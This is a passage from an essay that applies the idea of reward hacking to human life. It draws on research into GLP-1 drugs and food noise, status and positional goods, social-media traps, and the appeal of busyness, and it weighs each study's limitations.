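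Many users say that the drugs quieten *food noise*, which Emily Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025) define as persistent thoughts about food that a person finds unwanted or distressing. In a survey of 550 Americans on semaglutide, presented in 2025, 62 percent said they had thought about food constantly before starting the drug, and 16 percent said they still did. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the survey, and respondents had to remember how they felt before treatment. The survey may also have missed people who stopped taking the drug because it didn't help them. Still, food noise fits the idea of wanting without liking well, since these thoughts draw people to food but give them little pleasure.

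Wonkyung Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity through electrodes implanted in a woman with severe obesity and uncontrolled eating who was taking a related drug, tirzepatide. For the first few months, her preoccupation with food almost disappeared. So did a pattern of activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, that had accompanied such preoccupation in other patients. Then both returned while she was still on the drug. A single case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the drug's effect may not always last.

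An artificial signal of fullness can mislead people too. Someone who no longer feels hungry may eat fewer crisps but also too little protein. In a subgroup of Wilding's trial who had their body composition measured, about 40 percent of the weight lost was lean tissue, which includes muscle. Any large weight loss includes some lean tissue, but people on these drugs can't rely on appetite to notice when a meal has been too small.

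Changes in shopping show which foods lose their appeal when people start GLP-1 drugs. In *The No-Hunger Games* (2025), Sylvia Hristakeva, Jura Liaukonytė and Leo Feler linked a survey of drug use to the purchases of about 150,000 American households. Households in which someone started a GLP-1 drug cut their grocery spending by 5.3 percent within six months, and higher-income households cut it by more than 8 percent. Spending at fast-food restaurants, coffee shops and similar places fell by about 8 percent. Among groceries, spending on savoury snacks fell most, by about 10 percent. Spending on sweets and baked goods fell less, while spending on yogurt and fresh fruit rose slightly.

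Household spending understates the change for the person taking the drug, because it includes food for relatives who eat as before. The study also wasn't randomised, so people who started the drug may have decided to eat better at the same time. But about a third of users stopped taking it during the study, and their households' spending returned to its earlier level. These households bought slightly more sweets and chocolate than before the drug was started, which suggests that it had made these foods less appealing without removing what people had learned about them.

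## Status: when rank stands in for belonging and respect

People generally agree that food is supposed to nourish them, so it's fairly easy to say when a sweet taste has misled them. This is harder with status because psychologists disagree about what it is for. Some think people want status because it usually leads to being liked and included, which would make it a proxy. Others think people need status itself. If status is a need, much of what looks like reward hacking is just people meeting that need.

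### Proxy or need

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) argues that status is a need. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them. Status differs from power, since a supervisor who got the job through a relative can give orders without anyone looking up to him. It also differs from belonging, since a group may be very fond of a member whose advice nobody asks for.

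In their account, a fundamental motive must meet four criteria. Satisfying it must affect a person's long-term health and wellbeing, not only their mood. It must drive many kinds of behaviour, and it must appear across cultures, ages and personalities. Finally, it can't be a by-product of another motive, as a wish for ice cream is a by-product of hunger.

The evidence on the first three is decent. Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted positive and negative feelings better than having any other need met. Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus, and those with lower standing in their communities were more likely to develop an infection. As for behaviour, Anderson and colleagues retell a story about a company whose vice-presidents had identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One moved up to two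 pens, and within four days all of them had three.

The by-product test is harder to pass. The psychologist Mark Leary argues that people seek status to be accepted. In a 2001 experiment, he and two colleagues gave people false reports of how many members of their group had picked them as leader and how many wanted them as a member. Both reports affected people's self-esteem, and being picked as leader raised it even after the researchers allowed for how accepted people felt. That counts against Leary's view, but the experiment measured self-esteem just after the reports, not lasting wellbeing.

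In *The Local Ladder Effect*, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) compared how respect and income relate to wellbeing. They studied 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities, and measured each student's standing from other members' ratings, the student's own ratings and the leadership posts they had held. A student one standard deviation higher in standing scored about 0.35 standard deviations higher on wellbeing. For income rank within the group, the figure was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. But the income measured was mostly that of the students' parents, and a sorority member may have little idea what other members' parents earn.

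They also followed 116 business students from a month before graduation until nine months after it. Those who felt more respected at work than they had in class became happier, while changes in income made no reliable difference. The students reported their own standing in this study, so some may have felt more respected because they were happier.

Another study by Anderson and colleagues bears more directly on whether status is a proxy for acceptance. Among 315 American adults, status predicted wellbeing with a coefficient of 0.30 after the researchers adjusted for income, education, sex, ethnicity and extraversion. When they also adjusted for how accepted people felt, the coefficient fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. They take this to mean that status improves wellbeing because respect makes people feel accepted, and feeling accepted makes them happier. But that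 explanation is very close to what Leary proposed. The 2015 review cites the published version of the same research as evidence that status matters independently of acceptance, a claim that is hard to reconcile with this result.

Respect is easier to separate from rank, because a person can be treated with respect without outranking anyone. Tay and Diener asked people whether others treated them with respect, so their result is strong evidence that people need respect and much weaker evidence that they need to outrank others. Some people do seem to want higher rank as well. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. If being the only one with high status were a need, a group could never meet it for all its members.

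People probably need respect and acceptance from people they know, and income, job titles, expensive possessions and follower counts are proxies for that respect and acceptance. These proxies often work, but they can fail because people give status to those who *appear* useful. Anderson and colleagues note that a group may look up to someone who is confident but incompetent. A man who bluffs his way to admiration has hacked a reward if he wants people to respect him for his real abilities, but not if he only ever wanted the admiration.

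### Two neighbours and a car

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term *positional good* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for a good whose value depends on having more of it than others do. He compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, are each deciding whether to replace a plain car with an expensive one. The expensive car costs 3 units more and is no nicer to drive. Having the better car on the street is worth 4 units, and having the worse one is worth −4. The table lists Ann's result first, then Ben's.

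| | Ben keeps his plain car | Ben buys the expensive car |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps her plain car** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **Ann buys the expensive car** | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If Ben keeps his plain car, Ann gets 1 by buying and 0 by not buying. If Ben buys, she gets −3 by buying and −4 by not buying. She is better off buying in either case, and so is Ben. They both buy, so they are still level with each other, but each has lost 3 units. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

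Most expensive things have some use apart from rank. Let *v* be how much nicer the expensive car is to drive, *c* its extra cost and *r* the value of moving up from behind to level, or from level to ahead. Each neighbour buys when

*v* + *r* > *c*,

but if both buy, they gain only when *v* > *c*. With *c* at 3 and *r* at 4, they will both buy a car that is no nicer to drive at all, and they lose by it unless the extra comfort is worth at least 3.

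This differs from the mistakes that economists measure as internalities. Ann has no self-control problem and hasn't misjudged anything. Buying is her best choice given what Ben does, but each purchase harms the other person. A tax can therefore work better here than on biscuits. Any tax above 1 unit would stop both neighbours from buying, so each would save 3 units and pay no tax.

Competition for status isn't always wasteful. Surgeons who compete for their colleagues' admiration by losing fewer patients do a lot of good, whoever comes first. People can also avoid some contests. Status depends on the group, as Anderson and colleagues point out, so someone who ranks low at work may be the person everyone relies on at choir practice. Competing for status is worst when the contest produces nothing useful and is hard to leave.

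### Choosing between two worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people care about relative position in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked people to choose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health took the survey, and 48 percent turned down the higher income because it would have put them behind everyone else.

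Standard economic theory implies that nobody should do this. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank describes a similar choice, in which you could buy a 10 percent larger house in the richer world. He writes that modern theory rests on the premise that the richer world is the only correct choice, because people are supposed to care about how much they have.

The answers also depended on which good was being compared. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that people cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about their relative position in holiday time. In a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, health and safety were among the goods for which relative position mattered least. This fits Hirsch's idea, since two weeks at the beach are about as restful whether the neighbours get one week or four,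 while being good-looking helps partly because others are less so.

Nobody in the survey had to live in the world they picked. They may also have had practical reasons for preferring the lower income. In a world where everyone else earns twice as much, other families will outbid you for houses near the best schools, whatever the survey's assumptions about prices. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to such questions depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. The survey shows that many people say they would pay for rank, but field studies are better evidence of how rank affects them.

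### Finding out what other people earn

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer matched a national survey of about 10,000 Americans to average earnings in their local areas, each with roughly 100,000 residents or more. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar-sized fall in a person's own income. The association was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison caused it.

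Luttmer did not ask people about envy, and rich areas differ from poor ones in many ways. The size of the area also seems to matter. John Ifcher, Homa Zarghamee and Carol Graham (2018) found that Americans were happier when people in their own postcode earned more, but less happy when people across the wider metropolitan area did. Rich neighbours bring good parks and safe streets, which may outweigh the sting of being poorer than them.

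*Inequality at Work* (2012), by David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez, describes an experiment on how comparing pay with coworkers affects satisfaction. After a newspaper put the salaries of California's state employees online, the researchers emailed a random selection of University of California staff about the website, then surveyed staff a few days later. The email at least doubled use of the site. Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the email were less satisfied with their pay and their job and more likely to say they would look for a new job. Among people paid more than the median, the email had no effect.

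Lower-paid staff became less satisfied and higher-paid staff no more satisfied, even though nobody's salary had changed. Only about a fifth of the staff answered the survey, and resentful people may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured feelings within days of the news, and those feelings may fade or lead people to a better job.

Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 newspapers put them online, and looking up friends and neighbours became a popular pastime. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), Ricardo Perez-Truglia used Norwegian surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer people before and after the change. The happiness gap between them grew by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent. The gaps grew more among people with better internet access, which makes it less likely that something else that happened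 in 2001 was the cause.

Richer Norwegians may have gained what poorer ones lost, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean an overall loss. People also don't always resent someone else's higher salary. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022), Zoë Cullen and Perez-Truglia told some employees of a large Asian company what others there really earned. People who learned that their managers earned 10 percent more than they had thought worked about 1.5 percent more hours. When they learned the same about their peers, they cut their hours by 9.4 percent. A peer's salary shows employees where they stand now, rather than what they might one day earn as managers.

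### A card that shows rank

These studies show that low rank hurts, but not that people will pay for a mere sign of high rank. To test that, Leonardo Bursztyn, Bruno Ferman and colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank for *Status Goods* (2018). The bank phoned well-off customers and offered some a platinum credit card and others an upgrade with the same benefits but no platinum label. Of those offered the platinum card, 21 percent accepted, compared with 14 percent of those offered the other upgrade. Customers were also more likely to use platinum cards in social settings, where others could see them.

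When the bank made platinum cards easier to get, existing holders became more interested in moving up to a more exclusive one, though they had lost nothing except rank. In further experiments, raising people's self-esteem reduced their demand for status goods. Bursztyn and his co-authors call that evidence suggestive. It hints that at least part of the card's appeal comes from a need to feel worthy, which the card serves badly.

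### Paying to quit, alone and together

Social media offers the best measurements of a status trap, because researchers can ask people to give it up for a few weeks. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 about TikTok and Instagram to find out whether people use platforms they would rather nobody had.

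The experiment had three steps:

1. Students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed.
2. They answered again, supposing that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate too.
3. They chose between deactivating everyone's accounts, including their own, and leaving things as they were.

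In the third step, the researchers added or subtracted money until a student switched between keeping the platform and shutting it down. Turning down money offered for keeping it counted as paying to shut it down. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for losing their accounts, so that nobody would keep the platform running out of kindness.

| Result among users who took part | TikTok | Instagram |
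|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would give up to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Share who said they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

Articles about the study often give different figures, taken from an early draft. For example, *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) repeats $59 for quitting TikTok on one's own and $28 for closing it.

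The main result is the change of sign between the first row and the third. Economists usually ask users how much they would need to be paid to quit, and by that measure TikTok seems to be worth $55 a month to them. But the same users would on average give up $24 for TikTok not to exist.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by dropping an assumption. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's utility from using a platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) their utility from staying off it. Economists usually set *u*(0, *X*) to zero, as if a product couldn't affect people who don't use it. If being left out hurts, *u*(0, *X*) is negative. The person is in a trap when

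*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) > 0 and *u*(1, *X*) < 0,

where zero is their utility if nobody uses the platform. They are better off on it than off it, and would be better off still if it didn't exist.

The averages give a rough idea of how much being left out hurts. If using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user and is still $55 better than being the only one without it, then being left out is worth −$79. For Instagram the figure is −$53. Students who didn't use the platforms would have paid somewhat smaller amounts on average, $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram, though only 25 of these students were in the Instagram group.

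When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction or poor self-control, compared with 11 percent for Instagram. People may therefore stay on Instagram mostly because other people use it, while staying on TikTok may be partly the kind of personal mistake that economists try to correct with commitment devices.

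The second row of the table shows that students still wanted almost $40 to give up an account after most of their friends had left. This is odd if the platforms are bad for users because everyone is on them, since one might then expect students to care little about keeping an account. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some would enjoy being among the few with access and passing on new trends to the rest. That would make an account a positional good, a bit like the platinum card. It would also make the trap harder to escape, because each person who agreed to leave would be tempted to stay.

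A student who wishes TikTok didn't exist but keeps using it isn't clearly hacking a reward if staying meets the need for company better than the only alternative, which is quitting alone. But students may overestimate the pain of being left out, since people who were paid to leave Facebook while their friends stayed felt slightly better. If so, some students could quit without waiting for their friends to do the same.

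### Students and a shutdown that never came

The published deactivation study used only students, and just 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users were willing to join. Some refused because they didn't want to be without an account while their friends had one, so people who get the most out of Instagram were more likely to decline. When the researchers asked those who refused a hypothetical question, 39 percent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of the users who took part. The true share among students is probably between these two figures, which would still mean that many use Instagram but would prefer that it didn't exist.

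The evidence is thinner for people outside universities. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, acknowledge that students aren't representative and expect the size of the effect to differ elsewhere. They cite a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several popular platforms had never been invented. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Non-User Externalities*, surveyed people about 25 product markets and found that harm to non-users was widespread, with causes that varied by product. Neither survey involved money, and neither shows whether a fifty-year-old with a Facebook account is in the same position as a student on Instagram.

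A more serious problem is that the collective shutdown never happened. The researchers told students it would go ahead at a university if two-thirds of the students there were recruited, but they didn't reach that share at any university. They admit that this came close to deceiving people. In the trial's registry entry, Bursztyn (2025) describes the design as a "hypothetical-valuation survey" in which only randomly selected individuals are asked to quit for real. Someone who thinks a choice will never take effect can use it to express disapproval of TikTok without having to quit.

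Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the two-thirds target at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no fonder of the platform. The researchers also ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, which are also digital and run by big technology companies, but people who don't use them aren't left out of conversations. Students wanted to keep those apps, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. So the method doesn't automatically produce negative values, and general dislike of phones can't explain the Instagram result.

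The comparison with Maps only partly answers the objection. Far more people disapprove of TikTok than of maps, and that disapproval could still have inflated the answers. The two measures of dislike also rank the platforms differently. More users rejected TikTok than Instagram when money was involved, but more rejected Instagram when the researchers simply asked. The finding that many student users would prefer these platforms gone is fairly secure, because the answers to several questions support it, but the dollar amounts are much less certain. A trial in which whole friendship groups left together would be better evidence, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest something like it.

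### Likes as rewards

Platforms also turn esteem into a number. Giving a "like" takes one tap, and a post's count is visible within minutes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Björn Lindström and colleagues tested whether people learn from likes the way animals learn from food. They analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and forums about hobbies such as gardening.

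They drew on a theory of how vigorously an animal should work for a reward. Posting again very soon takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. If a person waits a time *τ* between posts, a simple version of the total cost is

*C*/*τ* + *Rτ*,

where *C* reflects the effort of posting and *R* is the average rate at which the person has been getting likes. The cost is lowest when

*τ* = √(*C*/*R*).

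Suppose *C* is 36. Someone who usually gets 4 likes a day should post every 3 days, and someone who gets 9 a day should post every 2 days. The theory predicts that people will post sooner when likes have been coming in faster, and the users did. Because popular people might post often for other reasons, Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted on a mock platform. People posted more quickly when the researchers gave out more likes.

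This shows that likes act as rewards, but not that anyone is hacking them. A gardener who posts more because people admire her dahlias may be making friends. To show a hack, researchers would need evidence that people gain likes in ways that leave them no more respected or included, and that this bothers them. William Brady and colleagues (2021) came a little closer to showing this. They studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. Outrage can earn approval from thousands of strangers while making a person less pleasant to spend time with. But they didn't measure friendships, so this is a guess about what such users lose.

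### Why people might be built to compare

If comparing ourselves with others makes us unhappy, it's odd that we do it so readily. Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan offer an explanation in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022). They simulated agents that learned by trial and error to find rewards, such as food in a grid of squares, and gave some of them an inner reward made of three parts:

inner reward = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *E*) + *w*₃(*r* − *A*).

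Here *r* is what the agent found, *E* is what it expected to find and *A* is a level it aspired to. The weights *w* set how much each part counts. The second part, the prediction error, makes the agent habituate, and the third makes it compare what it found with the level it aspired to.

Suppose every weight is 1 and the agent aspires to 0.8. An empty square gives it −0.8 (0 + 0 − 0.8), so it quickly learns to avoid squares it has found empty and try new ones. An ordinary agent gets 0 from an empty square and has no reason to prefer an unexplored one. When the comparing agent first finds food worth 1, its inner reward is 2.2 (1 + 1 + 0.2). Once it expects the food, the reward drops to 1.2. If its aspiration then rises to 1.5, the reward drops to 0.5.

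Agents with this inner reward learned faster and collected more food than ordinary agents in many environments, especially where food was scarce or moved around. They were also less happy, if happiness means the total of their inner rewards. Their dissatisfaction was useful because it kept them searching. If human brains work similarly, natural selection could have favoured people who are seldom content for long.

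The agents had no neighbours and compared what they found with an aspiration level. The simulation therefore applies to status only if other people's success sets that level for us, as Norway's tax records suggest it can. The simulation also can't show that human discontent evolved for this reason. Even in the simulation, comparison didn't always help. Agents did worse when their aspirations rose without limit, and when they had many similar options, because they kept abandoning good squares for others that were no better.

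## Busyness: when activity stands in for purpose

People who are making progress on something that matters to them are usually busy, so being busy can feel rewarding in itself. An overflowing inbox can provide that feeling as easily as work a person cares about. But activity also does some direct good, because most people dislike having nothing to do, and this makes busyness harder to classify as reward hacking than sugar is.

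### A walk for the same chocolate

Hsee, Wang and Yang (2010) argue in *Idleness Aversion and the Need for Justifiable Busyness* that people dread idleness but want a reason to be active. The researchers gave 98 students a 15-minute wait between two questionnaires. Students could hand in the first one just outside the room and then sit with nothing to do, or they could hand it in at a place 12 to 15 minutes' walk away and back. They got chocolate either way.

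Some students were offered the same chocolate at both places, while others were offered milk chocolate at one and dark at the other. Earlier tests had found the two kinds equally appealing, and the researchers varied which was at the far place, so on average the chocolate was no real reason to walk. Yet 59 percent walked when the chocolates differed, compared with 32 percent when they were the same. The walkers also said they had felt happier during the wait.

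Energetic, cheerful students may have been more likely to choose the walk. The researchers therefore ran a version in which they told students where to go, and those sent to the far place were still happier than those kept near the room. Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) adds that most students who only read a description of the experiment predicted that walking would be more pleasant. If the original students expected the same, many of them sat still despite expecting to enjoy it less.

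A walk also provides exercise and a change of scene, either of which might improve someone's mood. *We’re happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. Students who had come to evaluate a bracelet could spend 15 minutes either sitting idle or taking it apart and rebuilding it. Most sat idle when they had to rebuild the original design, but they tended to take up the task when they could make a different, equally attractive design. The busy students were again happier.

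These students used a flimsy excuse to do something they then enjoyed more than the alternative, so the results are evidence against the simple claim that people harm themselves by keeping busy. Hsee and colleagues go on to recommend "futile busyness", such as having governments build useless bridges to keep idle citizens occupied. A better mood over fifteen minutes is weak evidence for such a policy. The students also lost nothing by walking, whereas someone who spent two years building a bridge might be upset to learn that nobody needed it.

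Improbable Research's *The Need for Justifiable Busyness [study]* (2021) quotes Hsee and colleagues' claim that Sisyphus, condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever, was better off than he would have been doing nothing for ever. They also suggest that many of the goals people pursue are just excuses to stay busy. Their experiments can't show this, because no participant had a goal that mattered. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, leaves out their paper because it doesn't consider the paper's measure of happiness valid. The students' happiness ratings are still reasonable evidence of how they felt while they waited, but not of how happy a busy life is.

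### Alone with a button

In 2014, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported what looked like much stronger evidence that people hate doing nothing. They gave students an electric shock, then told them to entertain themselves by thinking for 15 minutes, alone in a bare room with a button they could press to shock themselves again. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once. One man, whom the researchers left out of their averages, gave himself 190 shocks. The researchers concluded that many people would rather have an unpleasant shock than be alone with their thoughts.

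Other psychologists looked at the same data and disagreed. *Maybe people actually enjoy being alone with their thoughts* (Nelson, 2014) found that 69.6 percent of the 663 people in the original paper's other studies of thinking called the experience at least "somewhat enjoyable". *Is thinking really aversive?* (Fox, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that 24 of the 42 students never shocked themselves. Of the 18 who did, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects, and only four mentioned boredom. On average, students had rated the shock only slightly unpleasant.

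Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that comparisons are more informative than the labels on a scale. People at home who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment 6.87 out of 9, while those who could only think rated theirs 3.20, though each group had only 15 people. Between 32 and 54 percent of participants in the home studies admitted breaking the rules by doing something else. Wilson and colleagues also doubted the curiosity explanation, because everyone had already felt the shock. But preferring a film to your own thoughts doesn't have to mean you find your thoughts unpleasant, and Fox and colleagues compare that inference to deciding that people dislike chocolate because they enjoy sex more.

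*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments, with 254 people in total, that tested explanations for why people give themselves electric shocks when left to think. The shock was adjusted until each person found it slightly painful, and between 59 and 89 percent still shocked themselves. When people could choose the strength, most tried every level, although a weak shock should have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from thinking. In one experiment they could press a button that did nothing, yet 30 of 34 people also gave themselves shocks. Giving people pleasant topics to think about made no significant difference. People pressed most often in the first few minutes, although boredom should grow over time.

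These results favour curiosity, but one is weaker than reported. The share of people who shocked themselves during the wait fell from 89 percent in the first experiment to 80 percent when people could try every strength beforehand. Eder and colleagues report this drop as statistically significant, but their test treats the 89 percent as exact when it is an estimate from 70 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, the drop is no longer significant. The other results still suggest that the famous shocks had more to do with curiosity than with an aversion to idleness.

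*What to do when there is nothing to do?*, a review of research on idle time at work, reports that employees in a wide range of occupations find such time highly unpleasant. In *The Downside of Downtime* (2018), Andrew Brodsky and Teresa Amabile found that people worked more slowly when they expected to have nothing to do after finishing, but not when they expected to be free to browse the internet. Stretching out a job lets a person feel and look busy without getting any more done.

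### Urgent tasks before important ones

Keeping busy does more harm when it takes time from something better. This can happen when people choose a task because its deadline is near. In *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018), Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee tested whether people favor a task with a deadline even when the deadline gives them no good reason to choose it.

Researchers asked 124 people to choose between two similar tasks, both writing product reviews. One paid three Hershey's Kisses and the other paid five. When the deadlines were the same, 13.3 percent chose the worse-paid task, according to Why We Buy, a marketing newsletter. For another group, the worse-paid task was available for only 10 minutes and the better-paid one for 24 hours. In that group, 31 percent chose the worse-paid task, according to the Press Herald.

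The short deadline raised the share who took the worse deal by about 18 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 20 of 64 people in the short-deadline group and 8 of 60 in the other. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 32 points. Even with the short deadline, most people took the five chocolates.

In ordinary life, it often makes sense to do urgent tasks first. A bill due today may matter less than a job application due next month, but someone can pay the bill and still have time for the application. Important tasks also tend to be harder and have less certain benefits. Zhu, Yang and Hsee designed five experiments to rule out these reasons, and people still favoured tasks that seemed about to expire. Participants chose the important task more often when the researchers drew their attention to the reward for each task.

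Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the tendency to choose urgent tasks over important ones was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy. If so, busyness could sustain itself, since a person with too much to do would spend more time on whatever expires next and leave important work until it became urgent too. Planning may help. In a laboratory game where tasks had different deadlines and point values, players balanced deadlines against points better when they could plan the order in advance.

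There is some evidence of a related habit outside the laboratory. In *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and colleagues studied six years of records from a hospital emergency department. When the department was busier, doctors tended to pick easier patients. This seemed to raise the number of patients they treated in a shift, but after adjusting for the complexity of the cases, the researchers found that doctors who did it more got less done. In a follow-up experiment, people chose easier tasks partly because finishing them gave a sense of progress. Francesca Gino, a co-author, lost her post at Harvard in 2025 after the university found research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, though the main result here comes from the hospital records.

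A count of patients seen omits difficulty, so a doctor can raise it without doing more for patients.

### Busyness as a mark of status

Busyness can also impress other people. A century ago, the economist Thorstein Veblen wrote that the rich displayed their status by not having to work. Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan argue in *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017) that Americans now often display it by being busy. In one of their experiments, people read about a 35-year-old man called Jeff, who either worked long hours and had a full calendar or didn't work and led a life of leisure. Americans rated the busy Jeff as having higher status.

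According to Bellezza and her co-authors, Americans assume that a busy person is competent and ambitious, and therefore scarce and in demand. Busyness raised status more among people who believed that hard work lets anyone move up in society. Italians instead gave the leisured Jeff higher status, perhaps because they took his leisure as a sign of wealth. The comparison is slightly biased against leisure, since a man of 35 who doesn't work may be unable to find a job rather than rich. But the researchers found similar results with milder signals of busyness, such as Facebook posts complaining about being too busy.

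People also treat effort as a sign of good character, even when it produces nothing extra. In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Jared Celniker and colleagues asked people to compare workers who produced the same amount with different degrees of effort. Participants judged the harder worker to be more moral and a better partner to cooperate with, but not more competent.

This gives people a reason to look busy. Someone who wants colleagues to respect their work may find it easier to mention a packed diary than to do the work well. Busyness is also partly a positional good, like the two neighbours' expensive cars. If everyone in an office answers emails at midnight, nobody looks especially dedicated, but anyone who stops may look lazy.

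### How much free time is good for people

If idleness is unpleasant and overwork is harmful, the best amount of free time is probably somewhere in between. In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021), Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield analysed a survey in which 21,736 Americans described how they spent the previous day. Wellbeing rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and fell after about five hours. In separate data on 13,639 working Americans, wellbeing also levelled off but didn't clearly fall.

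People with more than five free hours a day may be unhappy for other reasons, such as illness or losing a job. To test the effect of time itself, the researchers asked people to imagine having a certain amount of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to feel worse with 15 minutes a day than with three and a half hours, mainly because of stress. They also expected to feel worse with seven hours, because they would feel unproductive. People told to imagine spending the seven hours on something productive, such as exercise or a hobby, did not expect to feel worse.

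These were forecasts, and people are often wrong about how a change will make them feel. Still, the results fit Hsee and colleagues' finding that people like to be occupied and want a reason for it, and they suggest that the activity doesn't have to be paid work. The review *Busyness, mental engagement, and stress* proposes that mental performance may also be best at moderate to high levels of busyness, though this is untested. It adds that a full schedule may be less stressful for people who choose their own activities.

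Many workers have too little free time. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work 55 hours a week or more have about a 35 percent higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40. Damage to blood vessels can build up for years before a person notices it.

Trials of shorter working weeks suggest that many people would be better off working less. In *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek* (2025), Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees of 141 organisations that cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. The employees reported less burnout and better mental health afterward, and those whose own hours fell most improved most. Employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours showed no such improvement.

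The organisations that tried the shorter week had volunteered, and employees who hoped to keep their long weekends had a reason to give favourable answers, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere. But the organisations had prepared for the trial by looking for work they could drop, such as unnecessary meetings, and most kept the shorter week after the trial ended. Some of the activity they dropped had evidently kept people busy without achieving much.

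People don't always buy free time when they can afford it. In *Buying Time Promotes Happiness* (2017), Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave 60 working adults $40 to spend on each of two weekends, once on something that would save them time and once on a material purchase. They were in a better mood after buying time. But when the researchers asked 98 other people how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2 percent mentioned saving time. Two weekends are too few to show whether buying time makes people happier in the long run, but the survey answers suggest that people overlook the option.

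### Which findings have held up

Much of this research depends on small experiments, and one attempt to repeat a related finding went badly. A paper called *Goal Conflict Encourages Work and Discourages Leisure* claimed that people whose goals conflict look for activities they can easily justify, and so spend more time on work and less on leisure. Joe and Leif (2021), in *Data Replicada #10*, repeated one of its experiments for Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of research. (Leif is the Nelson who reanalysed the studies of thinking.)

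Participants listed two of their goals and wrote about a time when the goals had conflicted or a time when they hadn't. They then browsed book descriptions for as long as they liked, up to five minutes. The researchers described the browsing to some people as work and to others as leisure. In the original experiment, with 210 people, writing about conflict increased the time people spent browsing when it was described as work by 0.58 standard deviations. In the two replications, with 1,008 and 1,127 people, the effects were −0.098 and 0.096, which average to almost zero.

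The effect on leisure replicated slightly better. Writing about conflict reduced leisure browsing time by 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations in the two replications, compared with 0.34 in the original study, but neither reduction was statistically significant. The original researchers replied that the replications took place in December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted people's goals and their ideas of work and leisure. They also noted that the effects on work and leisure differed significantly in the second replication. That is a fair point, but the difference came partly from the small effect on leisure, and the claim that conflict makes people work more still has little support.

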